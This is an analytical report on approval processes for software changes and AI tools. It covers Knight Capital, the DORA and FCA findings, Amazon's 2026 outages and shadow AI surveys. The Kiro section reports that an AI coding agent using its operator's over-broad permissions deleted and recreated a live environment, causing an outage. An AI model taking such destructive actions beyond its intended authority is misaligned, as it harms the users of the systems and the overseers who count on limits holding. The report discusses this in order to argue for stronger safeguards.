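These results are promising for a commercial product, but they do not come from a randomised trial that counted patient injuries. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that such filters have proved feasible in single-site studies. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested machine-learning warnings on live prescriptions, but had no comparison group, and one team member worked for a technology company. A filter also moves the possible failure to an earlier step, because the software may suppress a good warning before the doctor knows there is a decision to make. When a doctor overrides a good warning, the log at least records that it appeared.

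## Approving software changes: from approval boards to Amazon's 2026 outages

Unlike a nurse's drug error, which harms one patient, a faulty change to a bank's or shop's live software can affect every customer within seconds, although programmers can often reverse it quickly. Companies therefore check changes at several points between the programmer's computer and the servers that customers use.

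A programmer typically edits a copy of the code and submits the edit to a shared store that keeps every earlier version. Programs test the edit automatically. In many companies a colleague also has to read and approve it, a step called peer review, before it joins the main code. The team then deploys the new version, which means copying it to the live servers, often a few at a time so that a fault shows up before it reaches everyone. If there is a fault, the team puts the old version back.

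Some organisations add a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live software. The team writes down what it wants to change and when, what could go wrong, and how it would undo the change. The board, which may meet only once a week, approves, postpones or rejects the request. To keep the queue manageable, organisations commonly approve whole categories of routine "standard" changes in advance. "Emergency" changes, such as a repair during an outage, go through a faster process.

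### One server out of eight

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician made a mistake that nobody checked for. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

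The firm used a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers, to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight's staff began installing new code on the servers in stages, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. A technician did not install the code on one server. Knight did not have a second technician check the installation, and no written procedure required one.

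The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with that setting therefore ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg kept sending orders even when the customer's order was full.

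In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. In its October 2013 announcement, the SEC called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

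A second technician would probably have prevented this by comparing the code on the eight servers. That check is quick and has a clear answer, and a program could also have done it. A change advisory board would have been much less likely to help, because it would have been approving a plan to update all eight servers. A member who knew the old code might have asked why Power Peg was still there or why the new code reused its setting, but a committee outside the team is unlikely to include such a person.

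Knight also had warnings that nobody acted on. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not linked to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. An automatic cutoff would have contained the loss whatever its cause, even if nobody had checked the servers.

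### Delays and larger releases

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) is the best-known evidence against having someone senior approve every important change, which managers may want after a loss like Knight's. DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how organisations build and run software. Almost 1,000 people answered its 2019 survey. More than half worked in development, engineering or operations, 38% worked in the technology industry, and about half were in North America.

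Respondents reported how often their organisation released changes to the main application they worked on, how long a finished change took to go live, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of releases caused a problem that needed fixing. DORA used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar answers, to sort respondents into four levels of performance. The elite group, 20% of the sample, released changes several times a day, and at most 15% of its releases typically failed. The low group, 12% of the sample, released changes between once a month and once every six months, and 46% to 60% of its releases failed.

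Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. Even so, at most about 31% of respondents with formal approval can have been in the low group, because only 12% of the whole sample was. DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and a lower failure rate, the benefit that boards are meant to bring, and found no evidence of one. (One sentence in the report says that earlier research linked heavy approval to fewer failures, but it contradicts the text around it and is probably a slip.)

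DORA's explanation is that waiting for approval makes teams release changes in larger batches, which fail more often and do more damage. For example, suppose a team finishes 50 changes a week and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage. If the team releases them one at a time, each release has a 1% chance of causing an outage. If it waits for a weekly board meeting and releases all 50 together, the chance that at least one causes an outage is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

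The team makes the same number of faulty changes either way, about one every two weeks. Part of the rise from 1% to 39% therefore comes from counting failures per release, as DORA does. But a failed release of 50 changes is worse than a failed release of one. The engineers have to work out which of the 50 caused the failure, and restoring the old version also removes the good changes. The changes can also interfere with one another, and 50 changes make 1,225 possible pairs. The board's review is worth the wait only if it catches enough faults to outweigh these problems.

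DORA found support in its data for the idea that approvals cause delay, which leads to larger batches and more failures. But the survey covered a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the approvals or the failures came first. Organisations often add approvals after a run of outages, as DORA points out in its guidance. A board set up for that reason would be associated with failures even if it was reducing them. Size also complicates the comparison, because organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey. DORA suggests two likely causes. One is heavy processes. The other, which would cause trouble with or without a board, is software whose parts depend so closely on each other that a change to one can break another.

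Respondents also answered from memory, and the same person described both the approval process and the results. A programmer who resents the board may recall more of the failures that followed its meetings. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that formal approval does not bring a large, obvious improvement in reliability, and weaker evidence that it makes reliability worse.

### Boards that rarely reject anything

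In a 2021 review, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analysed data on actual changes instead of survey answers. The data covered more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. But the firms themselves decided which changes to call major and which incidents to blame on a change.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
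|---|---|---|
| All changes | More than 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | More than 33,000 | 1.5% |

Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved more than 90% of those they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. This led the FCA to question whether the boards were an effective check.

Major changes caused incidents at more than twice the overall rate, but firms send changes to a board because they are large and risky. People from the firms told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the boards made things worse. Without a board, it might have been 6% or still 3.8%.

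The approval rate is also ambiguous, much like the rate at which hospital doctors override warnings. If 5% of proposed major changes are harmful, a perfect board approves the other 95%. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. A firm that made 1,000 major changes at the average failure rate would have had 38 incidents, and a board with no rejections would have approved every change that caused them. Some of those faults would have been impossible to spot in a written proposal, so the firm needed a different check for them, such as a test.

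One reply is that the count of rejections doesn't measure the main thing a board does. The FCA suggests that many boards perform a "flight control" role. For example, a board can notice that two teams plan to change connected systems on the same night and reschedule one of the changes. It can also make teams prepare better, because people who expect to be asked how they will undo a change are more likely to have an answer. A team might even withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting.

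This is plausible, but the FCA's figures can't show how large the benefit is, and most of it doesn't require the power to approve changes. A shared calendar and a short meeting could prevent clashes without delaying changes that don't clash. DORA recommends keeping boards to coordinate teams, help them improve their processes, and settle business questions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. It thinks boards are good at spreading news of a change, but that their members may be too far from the code to understand what the change will do.

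The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which supports DORA on the size of releases. Its findings do not support getting rid of formal oversight, because firms whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year had proportionately fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Oversight may improve with practice, or firms that keep having incidents may keep reorganising.

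If boards are slow, some teams may label a major change "standard" or "emergency" to avoid them. The FCA's figures are only weak evidence that this happens. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes but almost 20% in some firms, which could mean that teams were using the label to save time. However, the FCA linked emergency changes to old infrastructure, which may need more urgent repairs. Emergency changes also led to new incidents slightly less often than other changes, whereas disguised major changes should have led to them more often. But an emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, so staff may not record further trouble as a new one. To find relabelling, someone would have to read a sample of the emergency requests and judge whether each had been urgent. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove the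 motive for relabelling.

### Review by a colleague

DORA recommends peer review and automatic tests instead of a board. A colleague on the same team reads each change before it is merged into the main code, and the system records who approved it. This review can also satisfy segregation of duties, the requirement in many regulations that someone other than the author approve a change. Automatic limits guard against problems the colleague might overlook. For example, DORA suggests blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

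In the formula for harmful items getting through, peer review should raise c, the chance that the reviewer catches a fault, because the reviewer knows the code and sees one small change at a time. It should also lower b, the share of work that bypasses review, because approval takes hours instead of a week. But the FCA found that firms relied heavily on manual testing and peer review, and described both as prone to human error. A colleague who receives too many edits, or overly long ones, can rubber-stamp them as easily as a committee can. Peer review also has no effect on changes that reach live servers by another route.

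### Kiro and the missing second person

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported the following February, citing unnamed employees, that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to the same article, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

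Amazon disputed the story. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that it could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise, and that the problem was "user access control", not AI autonomy.

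The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a problem. Companies often leave permissions broad because they count on that hesitation, which an agent may lack.

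The safeguards Amazon added in response included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that at least some engineers could previously get that access without review. In TechTarget's article, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, says nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI is involved.

In November 2026 the head of AWS, Matt Garman, argued that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. If the reports are right, Kiro had exactly its operator's permissions in December, so it already met the minimum standard. Only the stricter limit, giving Kiro far fewer permissions than its operator, would have prevented the interruption.

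### The March outages and the 90-day reset

Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS, had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In one, on 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. In another, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, and Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders. These figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV reported on in *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*.

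Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a regular meeting on 10 March to the outages. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for the meeting listed changes made with the help of generative AI as one factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both that report and Amazon's denial of it. The company contested most of the coverage in a statement on its website and in replies to journalists.

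| What the press reported | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of incidents | The recent outages were separate and unrelated, and only one involved AI tools in any way |
| AI-written code caused outages | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| An AI tool was behind one outage | An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The cause was "unrelated to AI", and Amazon's systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have |
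| Junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | False. There are no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| The company called a special meeting about AI failures | It was a routine weekly review of operations |
| AWS was involved | The incidents affected only the retail business |

Amazon's claim that the third incident in the table was unrelated to AI is doubtful. An outdated wiki can mislead anyone, but an engineer reading it directly might have noticed its date. An engineer who gets the same information from a tool, in a confidently worded answer, has less reason to doubt it, so this may be a case of automation bias. Amazon knows far more about the causes than outsiders do, and the deleted reference may have been a mistake, but the company has published too little about the incident to settle the question.

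The reported remedy was a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review any change to these systems, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell described this as adding "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the site while the company worked on longer-lasting safeguards.

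The reports of the reset and Amazon's denials can both be true. Amazon denied making a rule for engineers who use AI, while the reset, as the press described it, applied to particular systems regardless of who or what had written the code. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and a spokesperson's denial of the senior approval rule without noting a conflict. Choosing by system is also more sensible than choosing by whether AI wrote the code. If Amazon is right that none of the outages involved AI-written code, a special review of such code would not have prevented any of them.

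A second reviewer is less certain to help. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of faults, together they catch 84%. But the rule doubles the reviewing work, and each reviewer may count on the other to have read closely. If this lowers each reviewer's chance of catching a fault below about 37%, the pair catches fewer faults than one reviewer who catches 60%.

It also would not help with a change that nobody reviews. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage, by far the more damaging of the two, followed a change that an engineer deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not explain whether the engineer avoided the process, forgot it, or used a tool that did not require it. In each case, the useful part of the reset would be the automated system, if it blocks changes that lack recorded approvals.

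In Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer describes the heavy approval process in place when they joined the team behind the company's Ring doorbell cameras at the end of 2023. The team had switched off automatic deployment. Staff froze updates weeks in advance for testing, copied version identifiers and links to test results into documents by hand, and collected approvals from several leaders. The engineer thinks this gave everyone a false sense of security, because people make mistakes when they check long lists. This is one person's opinion, but the freezes are an example of the delay that DORA blames for large releases.

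The 90 days would have ended in June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether the rule of two reviewers lapsed then, or whether outages had become rarer. In October it revised its stated expectations for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explains that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. The change may reduce the pressure to produce code with AI for its own sake, but it doesn't settle how many people should review the code.

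### More code for each reviewer

The amount of code seems to be growing quickly. In InfoCom's *Η AI δεν αντικαθιστά τους προγραμματιστές, αλλά αλλάζει τον ρόλο τους* (June 2026), the senior Amazon engineer McLaren Stanley says that teams using AI in pilot projects made 4.5 times as many releases on average. If each release still needed the same kind of review and the number of reviewers stayed the same, they would have 78% less time for each one. Smaller releases would ease this, and DORA's argument suggests that they would also be safer. Stanley's figure covers only selected projects, and Amazon, which sells AI coding tools, has an interest in publicising it.

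Amazon's engineers had noticed the shift a year earlier. *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, a May 2025 article by Jacobs that draws on New York Times reporting, describes engineers who spend less time thinking through designs and more time checking AI-generated code. Some teams had shrunk by half while managers expected the same amount of code. Jacobs also reports that nearly 80% of the AI-generated code Amazon's engineers reviewed went live without further changes. Like the approval rates of the British boards, this could mean the code was good or the reviewers were in a hurry.

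By March 2026, Amazon engineers were reporting more incidents that needed a rapid response to prevent an outage, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. The company had announced 16,000 corporate job cuts in January but denied that they had led to more disruption.

Outside Amazon, a survey of 1,100 developers that the software company SonarSource published in January 2026 found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). SonarSource sells a tool that scans code for faults, so it benefits from such worries. The question was about what developers do with their own AI-generated code, though TechTarget treats the result as a gap in peer review. If an author submits code without reading it, the colleague who reviews it may be the first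 person to read it, and can no longer count on the author to explain what a line is for.

These figures suggest that reviewers have more to do and less help from authors, but they don't measure how long reviewers spend on each change or how many faults they miss. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the workplace software company ActivTrak, which found that uninterrupted, focused work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. Reading code needs that kind of attention, but the analysis covered office workers in general, and people who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

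The engineer who described Ring's approvals imagines that AI raises an engineer's output from one change a day to five. If each change takes a colleague 20 minutes to review, the average engineer's reviewing would rise from 20 minutes a day to an hour and 40 minutes. Requiring two reviewers for every change would double that to three hours and 20 minutes. Few teams could keep that up for long, which is a reason to limit a two-reviewer rule to the most critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did.

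Software can do some of the checking. Stanley's team is rewriting Amazon's shopping apps in newer programming languages, partly because their compilers, which turn code into something a device can run, reject whole classes of mistakes before any person sees them. AI can also review code. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that testers overwhelmed by AI-generated code will turn to AI to keep up. He expects more outages as a result and wants traditional tests alongside the AI ones. Treadwell's plan for Amazon likewise combined AI safeguards with "deterministic" ones, which follow fixed rules. Fixed rules stay equally reliable however many changes they check, but they can catch only the kinds of fault that someone thought to write a rule for.

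## Company approval of AI tools and the use of unapproved ones

Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that people use at work without their employer's approval, is much harder to block than unapproved software changes. A software change has to pass through the company's own systems before customers see it, so the company can at least block it there, but an employee who wants a chatbot to summarise a report needs only a phone.

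Approving an AI tool typically involves several departments. An employee or manager submits a request explaining the tool's purpose and the data it would handle. The security team asks how the supplier stores that data and who could log in. Lawyers read the contract, including whether the supplier may train its models on what customers type. A privacy officer checks whether the tool would receive personal data and where it would send that data. The purchasing department negotiates a price and checks whether the company already owns a tool that does the same job. If these four reviews take two weeks each and run one after another, approval takes eight weeks.

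Meanwhile, the employee can open a free personal account in about a minute and paste in the report. The account may be for the same product the company is reviewing, but the terms are different. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to train its models but excludes those on its business plans by default. According to TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now*, the material also stays in the employee's account history after they leave the company, and the company has no legal or technical power to delete it.

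### How common is shadow AI?

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 44% of employees who use AI had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines. That figure combines 13% who said they did this "rarely" with 31% who said they did it at least sometimes. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The workplace findings come from the more than 32,000 workers among them, a number given on the school's *Media and Events* page.

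Breaking a policy is slightly different from using an unapproved tool. An employee can break a policy by pasting a customer list into an approved tool. If a company has no policy, its employees can use any tool without breaking one.

Surveys from 2026 cover unapproved tools more directly, but their results range from about a fifth to two-thirds of workers. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives one of the lower figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the highest, and *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes the sample for that survey. The other results appear in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) and Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026).

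| Sponsor or publisher | Who answered | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace technology | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
| Thomson Reuters, an information and software company | Government professionals | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
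| BlackFog, which sells security software | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with more than 500 staff | Using AI tools their employer has not approved | 49% |
| Okta, which sells login and access software | Knowledge workers in data-related roles | Using AI tools without approval | 52% |
| PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Secretly using banned AI tools | 66% |

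Wording explains only some of the spread. "Banned" is narrower than "not approved", so PagerDuty's figure should be lower than BlackFog's if the two samples were alike. But PagerDuty surveyed only office staff at large companies, who may use AI more and face more bans. Some of them may also have called a tool banned when their company had made no decision about it.

Other figures measure the share of companies or conversations. *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that shadow AI exists at 90% of companies. That figure comes from an MIT study that counted companies where workers use personal chatbot accounts, so a firm of 200 people would count even if only one of them used such an account. The browser security company LayerX found that 47% of AI conversations at work ran through personal accounts, according to PPC Land's *Nearly half of enterprise AI runs on personal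 accounts, study finds* (2026). A few heavy users could account for many of those conversations.

IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI at work and only 22% rely solely on tools from their employer, though some of the rest may have their employer's permission to use outside tools. Surveys also get higher numbers when they ask whether people have *ever* used an unapproved tool. Microsoft's figure for the UK is 71%, according to TechRadar's *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*, but a smaller share use such tools every week.

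Use of shadow AI also varies with seniority. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey of more than 1,000 American employees by the news site Cybernews, in which 59% of all respondents and 93% of executives and senior managers used shadow AI. A sample with more managers will therefore tend to produce a higher figure. Many of the people responsible for enforcing the rules also don't follow them.

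Many employees don't know whether their tools are approved. Of the 224 ChatGPT users that Nirschl and colleagues surveyed in Europe, 54% said their organisation had no policy on such tools or that they knew of none. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. So two colleagues who use the same chatbot could reasonably give different answers about whether it is approved. The surveys make it very likely that unapproved use is common in large companies, but they don't show whether it involves a quarter of staff or more than half.

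### Does slow approval cause it?

In Merge's *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026), 28% of employees said that approval was so slow that they skipped asking. In July 2026, Merge surveyed 1,500 full-time US employees who worked outside IT and security at companies with 100 to 10,000 staff. Merge sells tools for managing AI access, so it benefits if companies believe that slow access is the problem. Employees may also prefer blaming a slow IT department to admitting habit or carelessness.

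Even at face value, the figure leaves many personal logins unexplained. In the same survey, 47% of employees used a personal login or token for AI tools instead of access that IT had provided, so at least 19% must have done so without saying that slow approval stopped them from asking.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services. All but one of the organisations had seen shadow AI, and some interviewees guessed that 80% or 90% of staff used it. Some of the interviewees' explanations support Merge's. One said that an organisation planning in five-year cycles can't move fast enough to use a new technology. Another said that a company with four-year regulatory cycles can miss an opportunity if it doesn't plan the investment early. Approved tools also cost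 money, and some organisations tolerated personal accounts until they could provide an approved tool.

In several organisations, staff were already using ChatGPT when the first policy or approved tool arrived. Some carried on afterwards, out of habit or because they found the approved tool lacking. An earlier approved tool might have prevented the habit, so slow approval may explain how shadow AI began better than why it continues. Executives' enthusiasm for AI also encouraged people to experiment while the rules were still unclear. However, the interviewees were mostly describing other people's motives, and frontline staff might have given different reasons.

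Some unapproved AI use happens in products that have already been approved. Suppliers switched on AI features in software the organisations had already bought, and curious staff tried them before the security team had assessed them. One interviewee worried that AI could reveal a colleague's pay by analysing records the user was allowed to open. A faster approval process for new tools would not address this, because the organisation would have to review an existing product again when its features changed.

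Some companies ban AI tools outright, and some employees use them anyway. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight used it secretly. Three participants used it on a personal laptop. AI could describe diagrams and search long error logs that are laborious to read with a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen. Without AI, participants had to work more slowly or keep asking sighted colleagues for help.

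The figure of five out of eight comes from too small a sample to give a rate, and these workers had unusually strong reasons to break the rule. But the study shows that an approved tool doesn't help if the employee can't use it. One participant's company built its own version of ChatGPT, which did not work with his screen reader. Another participant was allowed to use certain models but described the intended use vaguely, fearing that more detail would lead to restrictions. That employee took part in the company's review, but the reviewers were judging a milder use than the real one.

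That fear could also keep people from asking for approval, since asking would reveal what they are doing to their employer. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 61% of respondents had at least once avoided revealing that they had used AI for their work. Employees who expect a refusal have little reason to ask, even if they would get an answer quickly.

Convenience is another rival explanation. In the Microsoft research, 41% of users said they chose tools they already used in their personal lives, while just over a quarter said their employer offered no approved alternative. Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring AI use, attributes the use of unapproved tools to awkward login procedures on approved ones. Confidence may also contribute. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team in charge of AI.

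A Microsoft 365 outage was a better test of whether access matters, because employees did not choose when they lost their approved tool. The security company CultureAI found that one in eleven users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, switched to another AI tool during the outage, according to ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. About 40% of those who switched used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. Together, these shares imply that about 1.2% of Copilot users entered such data into free or no-account tools.

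A lack of access quickly pushes some people to unapproved tools. But ten out of eleven did not switch, as far as CultureAI could see. Most people can put off a task for a few hours, so more might switch if they had to wait months for approval.

### Protections that staff invent

Kirlappos and colleagues argued that managers should learn from "shadow security", the protections that staff devise when they find a rule unworkable. These protections can show which rule gets in the way of the work, which danger the staff take seriously, and what they have misunderstood.

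People who use unapproved AI tools sometimes improvise their own safeguards. Nirschl and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which ChatGPT users removed or falsified personal details before typing them in. Some employers ask for similar precautions. Of the 103 people in the Nirschl survey whose organisations had a policy, 47 said it involved anonymising what they typed. Staff who improvise may do this less thoroughly, for example by removing a patient's name but leaving a birth date, an admission date and a diagnosis, which together can identify the patient. A manager who learned that staff were doing this could give them a list of details to remove, or a tool that removes them.

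Other precautions protect only the employee. Some of the software workers Cha and colleagues interviewed took care not to leave behind AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. The threat of punishment can also make company data less safe, because an employee who hides AI use by working on a personal laptop moves any company data involved out of reach of the employer's security software.

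Some organisations do learn from their staff's use of shadow AI. Several of the Australian operators preferred monitoring to blocking, partly so they could talk to staff about what they needed. The AI company Kore.ai looked at where ChatGPT and Claude were saving staff time, then brought both into an approved environment, according to one of its executives in the TechRadar article with Microsoft's UK figures. The executive doesn't say whether use of personal accounts fell.

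### Leaks and bans

In 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). The code was already on another company's servers, so the ban could only prevent further uploads. That November, Samsung announced its own family of AI models, Gauss, and said that employees were using it.

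Incidents at the Australian operators were less dramatic. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public tools, and one organisation's software for detecting data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several leaders considered the harm minor, and some said most of those involved had meant well. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that organisations become more tolerant of such use when they see no harm. Seeing no harm is also weak evidence of safety, because a company may never find out what happened to a file after it was uploaded.

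The best-known estimate of the cost of shadow AI comes from IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches. According to Canale and Soulis, one in five of these organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI, and organisations with high levels of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. This correlation doesn't show that eliminating shadow AI would save that much. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates or notice intruders, and either could make a breach more expensive.

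In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, behaviour such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools was most common among employees who said their organisation banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. These figures appear to cover only employees who use AI, so they may not mean that bans are ineffective. Under a ban, people who follow the rules aren't counted, and the group is mostly people willing to break them.

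Suppose a ban cuts the share of staff who use AI from 70% to 30%. If 67% of the remaining users upload sensitive data, that is 20% of all staff. Without a ban or policy, 33% of users would upload it, which is 23% of all staff. With these invented rates of use, the ban would slightly reduce risky uploads, even though the survey seems to show that it doubles them. Companies with more sensitive data may also be more likely to ban AI, which would distort the comparison further.

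The leaders of the Australian operators doubted that blocking could end shadow AI, because staff can use their own devices or photograph a screen. The one organisation that had seen no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, but it may have missed use on personal phones. Netskope, which sells software that monitors and blocks cloud services, credits blocking with limiting the number of AI apps that organisations use. In its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, the average organisation used 8 AI apps, up from 6 a year earlier, while the number Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600. But most of the new apps may have attracted few users. Blocking is more likely to work on a single app with a good approved substitute than on AI as a whole.

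### Do approved tools reduce the use of personal accounts?

Netskope's report also has the most useful before-and-after figures on this question. They come from anonymised records of its customers' internet traffic between October 2024 and October 2025, so they don't depend on what employees admit. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows and from Netskope's finding that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled.

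| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| AI users with a personal account | 78% | 47% |
| AI users with an account their organisation manages | 25% | 62% |
| AI users with both | 4% | 9% |
| Managed-account users who also use a personal one | 16% | 15% |
| People using personal accounts, for every 100 AI users at the start | 78 | 141 |

The share of AI users with personal accounts fell by 31 percentage points, but the number of people with them probably rose by about 80%, because the total number of users tripled. The 80% figure is a rough estimate that combines averages from organisations of different sizes. The fall in share doesn't necessarily mean that approved tools replaced personal accounts. If most new users started on managed accounts, the share could have fallen without anyone giving up a personal one.

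The fourth row is more encouraging. About 85% of people with a managed account did not also use a personal one, and that share held steady as managed accounts spread. This suggests most people are content with an approved tool once they have it. However, people who choose a managed account may be those who would have followed the rules anyway, and Netskope's records don't cover personal phones that never connect to the company's systems.

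Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) found that employees often did company work in free personal accounts and used their employer's accounts for things unrelated to their jobs. The mix of tasks was nearly the same whichever tool they used. Many people may therefore use whichever account is already open, rather than choosing the personal one for a particular ability. In that case, an approved tool would help most if it were the easiest to reach, for example by opening automatically without a separate login.

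Neither company compared organisations that introduced an approved tool with similar ones that did not, so the size of the effect is unproven. There is even less evidence for approving low-risk uses faster, such as letting staff use a new tool immediately with public information while the full review for customer data continues. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. This suggests that quick approval would remove a common excuse, but not that people would behave differently.

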